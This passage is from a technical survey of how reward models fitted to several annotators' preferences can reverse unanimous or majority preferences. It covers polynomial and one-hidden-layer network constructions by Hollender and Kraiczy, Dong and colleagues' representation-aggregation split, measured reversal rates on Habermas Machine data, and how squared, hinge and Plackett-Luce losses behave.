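Suppose each response has d features. A set of feature vectors is affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can satisfy this condition. If they do, the difference vectors between one response c and each of the others are linearly independent, so the equations

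θ·(φ(y) − φ(c)) = r(y) − r(c)

have a solution for any rewards we choose. The linear fit then produces the same reward gaps as the free-score fit, so with complete data it respects every unanimous preference.

The three-annotator example has four responses in two dimensions, one more response than a linear model can score freely. A third feature would remove the reversal. If a, b and c have the value 0 on this feature and c′ has any other value, the linear fit puts c′ 1.14 above c, as the free-score fit does. But if that value is only 0.01, the feature needs a weight of about 114, and a strong enough penalty on large parameters would bring the reversal back.

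Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a linear reward cannot produce most rankings of more than d + 1 responses. In two dimensions, each pair of responses ties at two opposite directions of θ, and the ranking changes only at those directions. A linear reward can therefore produce at most m(m − 1) tie-free rankings of m responses, which is 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four responses and 90 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten.

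Real reward models have thousands of features and usually only a few responses per prompt, but they use the same θ for every prompt. The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so the guarantee requires these difference vectors to be linearly independent across the whole dataset. With 4,096 features and four responses per prompt, each prompt takes up three dimensions, so the condition must fail beyond 1,365 prompts. The learned reward may still agree with unanimous preferences, but the guarantee no longer applies.

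### Polynomial rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but allow the reward to be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree k. With two features x and y, a quadratic reward has the form

r = θ₁x + θ₂y + θ₃x² + θ₄xy + θ₅y².

This reward is linear in five features, so it can give any scores to up to six suitably placed responses. It can reproduce the free scores in the three-annotator example, which removes the reversal.

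The failure returns when there are more responses. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every degree k there is a dataset on which the best polynomial of degree at most k violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and any other loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero.

Their construction uses two features (x and y), three annotators and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, numbered from c₀ upward. Two annotators care only about x and the third cares only about y. All three prefer c₀ to c₁. On every other pair, the first two prefer the higher-numbered response and the third prefers the lower-numbered one.

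Hollender and Kraiczy first put c₀ and c₁ at the same point, the origin, so the two must tie. Given that tie, a unique set of free scores minimizes the loss, and these scores increase from c₁ upward. For k = 2 and the Bradley–Terry loss, the scores of c₁ to c₇ are about 0, 0.27, 0.44, 0.62, 0.79, 0.97 and 1.16.

These scores determine where the other responses go. Hollender and Kraiczy draw k parallel lines, none of them through the origin, and put k + 1 responses on each. They place each response at the point on its line where −x − y equals the response's best score. For k = 2, c₂, c₃ and c₄ go on the line y = −2x + 1, and c₅, c₆ and c₇ go on y = −2x + 2, with c₇ at about (3.16, −4.31). The polynomial −x − y then gives every response its best score, so no other reward can have a lower loss.

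No other polynomial of degree at most k does equally well. If one did, its difference from −x − y, after removing any constant, would be zero at every response. Along each of the k lines, this difference is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most k with k + 1 zeros, so it is zero on the whole line. It is therefore a constant multiple of the product of the k linear expressions that define the lines. That product is not zero at the origin, but the difference is, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

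The last step is to move c₀ to (δ, δ) for a small δ > 0. All three annotators prefer c₀ to c₁ because it is higher on both features, but −x − y gives it a reward of −2δ. As in the linear construction, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y by continuity when δ is small enough, so the fit ranks c₀ below c₁. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the reward r = x would produce the ranking that two of the three annotators share.

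The fitted reward falls as either feature rises, although every annotator values one of them and none dislikes the other. On every disputed pair, the response with the higher x has the lower y, and the difference in y is larger. Rewarding low values of both features therefore still favors the responses the majority prefers.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks of the form

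r = β + Σᵢ αᵢ max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to the network's width w. Each term is zero on one side of a straight line and slopes on the other side. The whole reward is therefore a surface of flat pieces that meet along at most w straight creases. For every width w ≥ 2, there is a finite limit W such that the best network with all its parameters between −W and W reverses a unanimous preference on some dataset.

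Hollender and Kraiczy use the same strategy as for polynomials. They place the responses so that a reward they choose gives every response its best score. They show that all the best networks must agree with this reward near two coinciding responses, and then move those two responses slightly apart. But networks with different parameters can give the same rewards, and the loss is not convex in the parameters. The proof must therefore cover all the best networks at once, and it uses the limit W to ensure that a best network exists.

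Their chosen reward depends only on x + y and has w parallel creases, with a different slope after each. A network of width w needs all its creases to reproduce these slopes, so none are left to correct the order of the unanimous pair.

To prove this, Hollender and Kraiczy use the fact that w lines divide the plane into at most q = 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 regions. They put 3q responses on each sloping piece of the chosen reward, with no three on one line. Wherever another network's creases lie, at least three responses from each piece share a region, and their scores determine the network's slope there. Except for a few choices of the slopes, the network can match all w of them only if its creases are parallel to those of the chosen reward. At least w − 1 of the creases then lie away from the unanimous pair, and one remaining crease cannot change the slope near the pair without spoiling the fit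 elsewhere.

Near the pair, the reward equals −x − y plus a constant. Moving one of the two responses by (δ, 2δ) makes it better for all three annotators but lowers its reward by about 3δ. The construction needs 27 responses for a network of width 2, 1,683 for width 10 and about 1.5 million for width 100.

This result also shows that the failure can occur when the features are learned rather than fixed. The hidden layer computes w new features from x and y, and the weights αᵢ combine them linearly. Training sets both the features and the weights, but the best network still reverses a unanimous preference.

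Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers of a fixed architecture, with suitable limits on the parameters. Their existing proof does not cover these cases because it relies on each hidden unit contributing one straight crease, which is not true in deeper networks.

### Choosing the data after the model

Both theorems fix the model's size first and then construct a dataset that defeats it. They show that no fixed size is safe for every dataset, but not that any single dataset defeats models of every size. For example, a cubic can give any scores to the eight responses that defeat quadratics, so the best cubic matches the free-score fit and puts c₀ above c₁. Nasipuri and colleagues summarize the polynomial result as showing that a larger reward class "does not help". That is right about guarantees for all datasets,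 but a larger model can help with a particular one.

Neural networks can also fit any dataset if they are large enough. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can take any values on n points with d features. So 56 weights are enough to give separate scores to the 27 responses on which a network of width 2 fails, although some of the weights may have to exceed the limit W. Transformers can need even fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) shows that a transformer can memorize labels for N sequences with a number of parameters that grows roughly as √N. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

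Matching the free scores on the training responses also doesn't guarantee sensible rewards for new ones. In the three-annotator example, many quadratics reproduce the free scores. If training starts with all coefficients at zero, gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest coefficients. That quadratic gives the new response at (−1, 0.5) a reward of about 136, compared with 1.51 for a. The reward is so high because the quadratic rises very steeply between the nearby points c and c′ to match the unanimous preference for c′, and it keeps rising beyond them. Two of the three annotators value the new response at 0.5 and a at 5, so a policy trained on this reward would strongly favor a response that most of the annotators consider much worse than a.

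Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the linear reward but add a separate adjustment to each response's score, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. This always works on the responses in the dataset, whatever their features. But a new response has no adjustment, so only the linear part of the reward can score it.

### Richer features and the loss

A reward model cannot give different scores to responses with identical features. Richer features remove some of these ties but also reveal disagreements that no single reward can fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the two effects.

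They start with the excess loss, which is how far the average loss exceeds the lowest value possible if each pair could have its own predicted probability. For one pair, predicting q when the true share is p adds

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let P be the share of annotators who prefer y to y′, and let P_φ be the average of P over all pairs whose features match those of y and y′. Dong and colleagues prove that, for any reward r computed from the features φ, the excess loss is the sum of two averages:

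- the representation term, which is the average of KL(P ‖ P_φ);
- the aggregation term, which is the average of KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for all pairs with matching features, so the aggregation term depends only on their average share. Dong and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

Their main example is the three-way Condorcet cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same reward. A model that uses both features can give all three different rewards, but no reward can reproduce the cycle. The following values are for the best reward in each case, with both responses in each pair drawn uniformly.

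| Features | Representation term | Aggregation term | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The second feature moves the loss from one term to the other without changing the total. In general, if the reward can be any function of the features, refining the features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because every reward function that was available before is still available.

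Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the aggregation term, based on how often Condorcet cycles occur, cannot fall as the features become finer. This is weaker than their description of richer features as enlarging the term, because the term itself can fall. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true for four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the features do not distinguish the responses with rewards 0 and 4. On average, these two beat the response with reward 1 in 61% of comparisons and the response with reward 2 in 50%, but the response with reward 2 beats the one with reward 1 in 73%. No rewards fit all three figures, so the aggregation term is positive. Features that distinguish all four responses reduce both terms to zero.

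The experiments used synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the representation term fell and the aggregation term rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. If each set of features refines the previous one and the reward is the best possible at every step, the total cannot rise. When it does rise with such features, the cause must be how Dong and colleagues obtained the rewards. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses with the same features, instead of fitting new rewards each time.

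### Unanimity and majorities with richer features

If two responses have identical features, a reward model must give them the same reward, even when every annotator prefers the same one. Features that distinguish the responses make it possible to respect that preference. If the reward can also be any function of those features and the data is complete, the free-score guarantee applies and the best-fitting reward respects the unanimous preference.

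A linear reward can fit worse than free scores even when every response has distinct features. In the three-annotator example, all four responses have different features, so the representation term is zero and the linear fit's total excess loss of 2.16 over the eighteen comparisons all counts as aggregation. The free-score fit has an excess loss of 1.34 on the same comparisons, so the remaining 0.83 or so comes from restricting the reward to be linear. The majorities in this example form a ranking, so a large aggregation term does not imply a Condorcet cycle.

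Richer features help much less with majority preferences. As the reward model becomes more flexible, its best fit on complete data approaches the free-score fit, which still ranks b above a in the five-annotator example even though most annotators prefer a. A larger model can therefore fix a Pareto failure on a given dataset, but not a majority failure that also occurs in the free-score fit.

### Training the features as well

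When developers train the features together with the final layer, the lowest achievable loss on a fixed dataset cannot rise, because they could leave the features unchanged. But a lower loss does not guarantee that the reward respects unanimity, as Hollender and Kraiczy's network shows.

Dong and colleagues study a different kind of joint training, in which the data change between rounds. Each round fits the features and the reward to the current responses, then shifts the distribution of responses toward those with high rewards. If the shift makes pairs whose differences the features fail to capture more common, the average error from the features grows, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. In a synthetic test with ten rounds, both that error and the total excess loss rose, while the aggregation term rose or fell depending on the number of feature dimensions.

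They also prove that this process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward, because their update rule repeatedly multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with its reward. Standard RLHF penalizes moving away from a fixed reference policy, so its policy can settle while the rewards still differ. The result is therefore a reason for caution about repeated retraining without such a penalty, but it does not show that joint training on a fixed dataset fails.

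## The spread of comparisons and measured violation rates

A larger reward model can remove a Pareto failure on a particular dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy also study keeping the reward linear and instead changing which comparisons it is trained on.

### Direction and length

An annotator with vector v prefers a to b when v·(φ(a) − φ(b)) is positive. This preference depends only on the direction of the difference vector φ(a) − φ(b), but the vector's length also affects the fit, because a longer one has more influence on θ for the same prediction error. Comparisons whose difference vectors point in similar directions also reinforce one another.

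Both effects work against the unanimous pair in the three-annotator example. The five disputed difference vectors have lengths between 1 and 2.2 and lie within 45° of one another. The vector from c to c′ is much shorter and points more than 100° away from each of them.

To separate the two effects, we can divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss, as Hollender and Kraiczy suggest. This leaves every annotator's preferences unchanged. The fit becomes θ ≈ (−0.40, 2.03), which scores c′ above c, as every annotator prefers. But if each disputed comparison occurs nine times as often as the comparison of c′ with c, the fit again scores c above c′, even with equal lengths. Normalizing the lengths also scores b above a, against the majority preference, as weighting by distance did.

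The distance between two responses' representations also seems to matter in trained reward models. Xie and colleagues compared the standard loss with their distance-weighted loss, NormBT, on the RewardBench pairs that only one of them ranked correctly. NormBT's advantage was largest on pairs with close representations. Layer normalization, which standardizes each response's representation separately, did not have the same effect, and it still leaves some pairs much farther apart than others. In one setting, accuracy on reasoning pairs was 75.4% with the standard loss, 73.2% with layer normalization and 80.7% with NormBT.

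### When a linear reward respects unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto optimality from the responses in the dataset to every possible direction. If all annotators prefer a direction x, meaning that v·x is positive for each of their vectors v, then θ·x must be positive too. This covers pairs of responses absent from the data, including responses that do not exist yet. When at least one unanimous direction exists, the condition holds exactly when θ is a weighted sum of the annotators' vectors with no negative weights. The original fit in the three-annotator example violates this condition because it gives the third annotator's vector a negative weight.

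Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each annotator's comparisons are spread uniformly over all directions.
- Every difference vector has length 1.
- At least two annotators have vectors that point in different directions.
- The loss ℓ(t) is convex, never decreases, is bounded below, and has a positive slope at t = 0.

Under these assumptions, a best θ exists, and every best θ satisfies Pareto optimality in all directions. The Bradley–Terry loss meets the conditions. The third assumption ensures that a minimum exists, since without any disagreement θ could grow without bound. The lengths may vary, as long as they are bounded and have the same distribution for every direction and every annotator.

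The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which are distributed the same way in every direction. One annotator's contribution to the loss therefore depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's vector. For a fixed length, the contribution falls as the angle shrinks.

Now suppose that everyone prefers x but θ·x is negative. Adding some of x to θ increases θ's dot product with every annotator's vector. Because θ points away from x, a small addition also shortens θ. Hollender and Kraiczy show how to choose how much x to add and how much to stretch the result so that the new vector has θ's original length but makes a smaller angle with every annotator's vector. This rotation toward x lowers every annotator's loss, so θ was not optimal. If θ·x is exactly zero, a nearby unanimous direction has a negative product with θ, and the same argument applies. The zero vector is not optimal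 either, because moving from it toward x lowers everyone's loss.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can find the direction of the best θ exactly. If s is the winner's lead in reward, the loss on a comparison is

log(1 + e^(−s)) = log(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)) − s/2.

The first term is the same for s and −s, so with uniform data its total depends only on the length of θ. The second term is linear in s, and its average over the directions an annotator prefers is a negative constant times θ·u, where u is the annotator's vector scaled to length 1. For a given length of θ, the loss is therefore lowest when θ points along the sum of these scaled vectors. If every annotator prefers x, every scaled vector has a positive dot product with x, and so does θ.

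In the three-annotator example, this sum points along (−0.19, 0.98), so a fit to uniform data would rank c′ above c. It would also rank b above a, because the third annotator's vector points directly against the move from b to a, while the other two annotators only slightly prefer a.

### When lengths depend on direction

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality when the directions of difference vectors are uniformly distributed but the vectors are longer in some directions than in others. This can happen even with two features and two camps of annotators. In their construction, the camps have nearly opposite preferences, and the length of the vector in each direction is the distance from the center of an ellipse to its edge.

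As a numerical example, suppose difference vectors along the second feature are twice as long as those along the first, and 60% of annotators have vectors at 45° while 40% have vectors at 223°. Pareto optimality requires θ to lie between these angles, but the fitted θ is about 42°. The two groups agree on only about 1% of comparisons, and the fit reverses all of them. If the lengths were equal, the fitted θ would be about 49° and the fit would reverse none of them.

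The fit moves because the annotators' choices contain no information about the length of the difference vector. A 60% vote corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 whatever that length, and a longer vector reaches this gap with a smaller θ, so the fit gives too little weight to the feature along which the differences are longer. The error matters here only because the camps are so nearly opposed that a change of a few degrees moves θ outside the permitted range.

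Balancing the directions is harder than normalizing the lengths, which is easy. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for overrepresented directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Developers could then reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. The paper does not establish how many comparisons would be enough, and they would have to cover a great many directions for a reward model with thousands of features.

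It is also unclear what "uniform" should mean. If a developer doubles the scale of one feature, evenly spread directions become uneven, even though the responses and the annotators' preferences don't change. Hollender and Kraiczy raise a version of this problem when they ask whether the feature space has any meaningful standard for rebalancing the data.

### Majorities under uniform data

Even in the ideal case of uniform directions and equal lengths, the fit can contradict majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy extend pairwise majority consistency to all directions by requiring the rule to return a θ that agrees with the majority in every direction whenever one exists. They prove that no strictly convex loss meeting the earlier conditions always satisfies this requirement.

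The proof uses two camps of annotators, one that cares only about the first feature and one that cares only about the second. When the camps are equal in size, by symmetry the best θ gives both features the same weight. The best θ changes continuously as annotators move from one camp to the other, so with a bare majority it still gives both features substantial weight. But the axiom requires θ to point exactly along the majority's vector.

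With the Bradley–Terry loss, the weights on the two features are proportional to the sizes of the two camps of annotators who care about them. If 51% of annotators care about the first feature, θ points along (0.51, 0.49), and the fit contradicts the majority on about 24% of comparisons. With 80% in the first camp, it contradicts the majority on about 8%.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here. It requires a reward that depends only on the first feature when 51% of annotators favor that feature, and only on the second when 49% do. Between these two cases, the required θ turns by 90°, while the Bradley–Terry fit turns by about 2°. They note that a gradual change may be preferable in many applications. Their doubt seems well founded if the annotators are written principles, since a developer who gives helpfulness slightly more weight than harmlessness probably does not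 want a reward that ignores harmlessness. Their doubt is less persuasive for a group of people who have agreed to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

### A linear program for fewer reversals

The theorems show that violations can happen but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations for linear rewards and compared the Bradley–Terry fit with two methods of their own.

Their first method adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear score. The adjusted scores must agree with every unanimous preference and, if the majority preferences form no cycles, with every majority preference. If there are cycles, the method orders the responses by how many majority votes they lose and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another always loses fewer votes. A linear program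 then finds the smallest adjustments efficiently.

Only θ can score new responses, and the smallest adjustments do not always give the best θ. In an example from the paper, one annotator ranks four responses, each with a single feature. From the best response to the worst, the feature values are −1, −2, 60 and −3. The first method returns a negative θ, which by itself reverses four of the six pairwise preferences, whereas a positive θ would reverse only two.

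The second method therefore adds a penalty whenever θ alone fails to put the preferred response ahead by at least a small margin. The penalty grows with the shortfall, so the problem is still a linear program, but the method only approximately minimizes the number of reversals. In the example, it finds the positive θ.

### Tests with growing disagreement

In the synthetic tests, Nasipuri and colleagues drew the responses' features at random and ranked the responses by a random linear reward to get a reference ranking. They then drew each annotator's ranking from a Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the reference. A dispersion parameter controls how much the annotators disagree. At 0 they all hold the reference ranking, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely.

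The main test had 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, with 20 random repetitions at each level of disagreement. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed a larger share of both unanimous and majority preferences than either linear program, and the difference grew with disagreement. The second linear program reversed the smallest share of both.

The results for unanimous preferences mean little at the highest levels of disagreement. When 11 people rank at random, they all agree on a given pair about once in a thousand times. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so each repetition would contain only about one unanimous preference.

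### The Habermas Machine data

The most informative test uses data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements intended to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements on a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues repeatedly sampled 500 elections (2,000 statements) and used a general-purpose sentence encoder to turn each question and statement into 768 features. They fitted one θ to all 500 elections in each sample. Their counts of majority pairs exclude unanimous pairs.

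| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| First linear program | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Second linear program | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The 500 elections contain 3,000 pairs, and the reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences and 500 majority preferences in each sample.

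Everyone in an election ranked all four statements, so the aggregation rule cannot be what reverses unanimous preferences. Reproducing the free scores would require 1,500 independent reward gaps, three for each election, but θ has only 768 components.

How the researchers fitted the model may also have contributed. They restricted each component of θ to values between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimizer after at most 100 steps. A limit on θ can cause a reversal even with a single annotator, and an optimizer that stops early may not reach the minimum to which the theorems apply. The 2.24% may therefore differ from the rate at which the best linear fit reverses unanimous preferences.

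The 22.71% figure is even harder to interpret because the free-score fit can also contradict majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how often it would do so on these data. They could have measured this by ranking the statements in each election by pairwise wins, which would also have shown how many of the reversals came from the linear restriction.

The comparison also favors the linear programs because they are scored on the majority preferences they are designed to satisfy, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to predict vote shares. In further tests with 500 elections, the advantage on unanimous pairs disappeared when the researchers reduced the number of features.

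| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: second linear program | Majority pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Majority pairs reversed: second linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 30.20% | 26.61% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

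With 500 features or fewer, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the linear program but more majority preferences. A likely reason is that the linear program penalizes reversing a 5–0 vote no more than reversing a 3–2 vote, while the Bradley–Terry loss penalizes reversing the 5–0 vote much more. When a reward has too few features to satisfy every preference, the Bradley–Terry fit is therefore less likely to reverse the unanimous ones. With 768 features, the linear program can satisfy nearly all preferences, so it rarely has to reverse one to satisfy another.

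More features helped both methods. For Bradley–Terry, reversals of unanimous preferences fell by almost three quarters between 150 and 768 features, but reversals of majority preferences fell by only about a quarter. This is expected as a linear fit approaches the free-score fit.

### From these rates to deployed models

The Habermas Machine results show that reversals of unanimous preferences occur with real rankings and ordinary text features, not only in specially constructed examples. But the rates apply only to rewards fitted on fixed features and tested on the pairs used for fitting. A reward with 768 parameters may match 500 elections closely without generalizing to new statements, so the linear program's low rates do not show that it would do better on unseen responses.

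The rates also provide little evidence about reward models whose developers train the representation as well. The counts don't reflect the size of each reversal, so a reward gap of 0.002 in the wrong direction counts as much as a gap of 2. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy that has them.

Other recent experiments come closer to deployed systems but do not measure violation rates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the scores of existing reward models with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The correlation was substantially lower for answers on which annotators disagreed, and also for answers of similar quality. The paper suggests that the models had mostly seen clearer cases in training. Part of the drop may simply occur because averages of conflicting ratings are noisier, and because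 similar averages leave less variation for any score to predict. A low correlation also does not show which preferences a model reversed.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues measured excess loss, which is a poor guide to the number of reversals because a reversal may barely change the loss. A direct test would need a fine-tuned reward model and several annotators' separate judgments of the same pairs, preferably pairs not used to train the model.

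## Squared, hinge and Plackett–Luce losses

The failures described so far come from fitting the Bradley–Terry loss. Fitting a different loss to the same rankings can change which response wins, but none of the convex losses below guarantees that a majority's first choice ranks first. With linear rewards, each of them can also reverse a unanimous preference.

### Squared loss

If the winner of a comparison leads by g points, the squared loss is (1 − g)². It is zero at a lead of exactly one point and rises again for larger leads. Suppose a share P of the annotators prefers a to x, and let d = r(a) − r(x). The average loss on this pair is

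P(1 − d)² + (1 − P)(1 + d)² = (d − M)² + 1 − M²,

where M = 2P − 1 is the majority margin of a over x. Only the first term depends on the rewards, so minimizing the loss means fitting the reward gaps to the margins by least squares.

With complete data, setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σₓ (r(a) − r(x)) = Σₓ M(a, x).

Only gaps matter, so we can choose rewards that add up to zero. With m responses, the left side is then m·r(a), and

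r(a) = (1/m) Σₓ M(a, x).

A response's score is therefore its average majority margin, including a margin of zero against itself. This average is a linear function of its Borda score, so the squared loss ranks responses by Borda count. In the five-annotator example, b again comes first.

| Response | Margins | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 over b, 0.2 over c | 0.133 |
| b | −0.2 over a, 1 over c | 0.267 |
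| c | −0.2 over a, −1 over b | −0.400 |

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) derives the same formula and shows that, with complete data, the margins are the sum of the fitted reward gaps and a cyclic remainder, which the fit discards. In the example, the remainder adds 1/3 to the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a. The fitted gap between a and b is −0.133, and adding 0.333 gives the true margin of 0.2. The fit therefore ranks b above a, although a majority prefers a. The majorities in the example do not form a Condorcet cycle, so margins can have a cyclic part even when majorities have none.

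The paper uses the size of the remainder to check how far the scores can be trusted. Here the remainder is 31% of the sum of the squared margins.

Least squares also works when some pairs have more comparisons than others, but it does not correct for differences in who labeled each pair. In the earlier example where two camps labeled different pairs, the squared loss scores b 1.17 higher than a, although everyone prefers a to b.

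IPO uses this loss with a target lead of 1/(2β) instead of 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that IPO does not assume a Bradley–Terry model and so allows non-transitive preferences. IPO can train on such preferences, but its scores still leave out their cyclic part.

### When a loss gives the Borda order

Let ℓ(t) be the loss when the loser's reward exceeds the winner's by t. For a strictly convex loss, the earlier derivation of the Borda ranking works whenever

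ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) = kt

for some positive constant k. Changing one vote from x to a then changes the slope of the total loss with respect to r(a) by the same amount, whatever the current rewards. Only the total number of wins matters. The difference is t for the Bradley–Terry loss and 4t for the squared loss.

For the exponential loss, ℓ(t) = e^t, the difference ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) grows much faster than t, so a vote's influence depends on the reward gap between the two responses. An and colleagues list the exponential and hinge losses as "Borda-like", but neither always gives the Borda order. Suppose 70% of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 30% rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Borda count puts a first, while the exponential loss puts b first, with a reward about 0.016 higher than a's.

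### Hinge loss

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − g), where g is the winner's lead, so it stops falling once the lead reaches one point. For a single contested pair, a gap of exactly one point in the majority's favor minimizes the average loss, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. This resembles majority voting, but only until there are three responses and each score is used in more than one comparison.

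In the five-annotator example, the unique best fit is r(a) = r(b) = r(c) + 1, so a, the majority's first choice, only ties with b. Raising a by one point would lower the loss on its comparisons with b by 1, but it would raise the loss on its comparisons with c by 2, or 1 for each of the two annotators who rank c above a. Raising b instead would increase the loss on its comparisons with a by 1 and wouldn't reduce the loss on its comparisons with c, because b already leads c by enough.

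Adding more responses can push a's score below b's. If d and e are added below c in every ranking, three annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e and two rank b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a. The scores that minimize the loss are 3 for b, 2 for a and c, 1 for d and 0 for e. Raising a's score to 3 would reduce the loss by 1 against b and 1 against c but increase it by 2 against d and 2 against e. So a scores below b and the same as c, although 60% of the annotators rank a first.

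When d is included but e is not, the best fit is not unique. If b, c and d have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a can have any score from 1 to 2 without changing the loss, so the ranking depends on where the optimizer stops.

The hinge loss can't reverse a unanimous preference when each response has its own reward. If everyone preferred a to b but the fit had r(a) < r(b), swapping the two rewards would lower the loss on their direct comparisons. The swap would not raise the loss on comparisons with any third response, because a beats each one at least as often as b does.

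Under the hinge loss, two responses can tie even when every annotator prefers the same one. Suppose six annotators rank a, b and four other responses. Four annotators rank a first and b second, and two rank a fifth and b last. Within each group, half the annotators list the other four responses in one order and half in the reverse order. All six prefer a to b, but the unique best fit gives both a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0. Raising a by a point would reduce the loss by 6 on its comparisons with b but increase it by 2 against each of the other four, or 8 in total. Lowering b by a point would change the loss by the same amounts. An and colleagues mark the hinge loss as Pareto optimal, which is correct only if a tie counts as respecting the preference.

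*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) identifies a similar problem in a different ranking task, where each item has some probability of being positive and a good ranking scores positive items above negative ones. The paper proves that the hinge loss can tie two items with different probabilities. Three items with probabilities of 40%, 45% and 70% meet the paper's conditions, and the hinge loss ties the first two. The comparisons in this task follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the Bradley–Terry loss would recover the full order.

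The hinge loss causes these ties because it has a corner at a lead of one point. Two responses with different records can both end up at that lead, since a small move in either direction raises the loss. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex loss cannot cause such ties if it is differentiable, never rises as the winner's lead grows, and is falling at a lead of zero. When the data are complete, the same reasoning rules out a tie between two responses if everyone prefers the same one.

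Squaring the hinge loss removes its corner, and a then leads b by 1/3 in the six-annotator example. But squaring does not help the majority in the five-annotator example. All the fitted gaps there are below one point, and in that range the squared hinge and the squared loss are identical, so b comes first.

### Plackett–Luce

The Plackett–Luce model describes whole rankings. It gives each response a positive weight w and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks a favorite from all the responses, then a favorite from those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to weight. The probability of the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c is

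w(a)/(w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b)/(w(b) + w(c)).

As Noothigattu and colleagues note, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry when each ranking contains two responses. The reward is then log w.

In the five-annotator example, the most likely weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.530 for b, 0.324 for a and 0.146 for c, so the majority's first choice loses again. At the best fit, the model predicts exactly as many picks for each response as the annotators made. The last response in each ranking doesn't count as a pick because no other responses remain to choose from.

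| Response | Actual picks | Predicted first picks | Predicted second picks | Total predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 first | 1.62 | 1.38 | 3 |
| b | 2 first, 3 second | 2.65 | 2.35 | 5 |
| c | 2 second | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2 |

The model predicts that 53% of annotators rank b first, but only 40% do. The prediction is too high because the model also has to fit the rankings of the three annotators who put b second.

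The lead of b over a is log(0.530/0.324), or about 0.49, compared with 0.31 when the same rankings are broken into pairs for a Bradley–Terry fit. If the Plackett–Luce model were true, both methods would recover the same weights given enough data. Han and Xu (2023) prove results of this kind in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, for the full likelihood and two simpler alternatives, under conditions on which objects are compared. The model is false in the five-annotator example, so the two estimates would differ even with many more annotators in the same proportions.

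Plackett–Luce does respect unanimity when each response has its own weight, every annotator ranks all the responses, and a best fit exists. The proof uses the probability of a ranking, which is a fraction. Its numerator is the product of all the weights, and its denominator is the product of the total weight of the responses still unranked at each step. Suppose everyone ranks a above b but the best fit has w(b) > w(a). We then swap the two weights.

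- The numerator does not change.
- The total weight does not change at steps where both a and b are available, or where neither is.
- At the steps after an annotator has picked a, up to and including the pick of b, only b is available. The swap lowers the total weight at these steps.

Every annotator's ranking becomes more probable, so the original weights were not the best fit. Equal weights are not the best fit either, because moving a small enough amount of weight from b to a would also make every ranking more probable.

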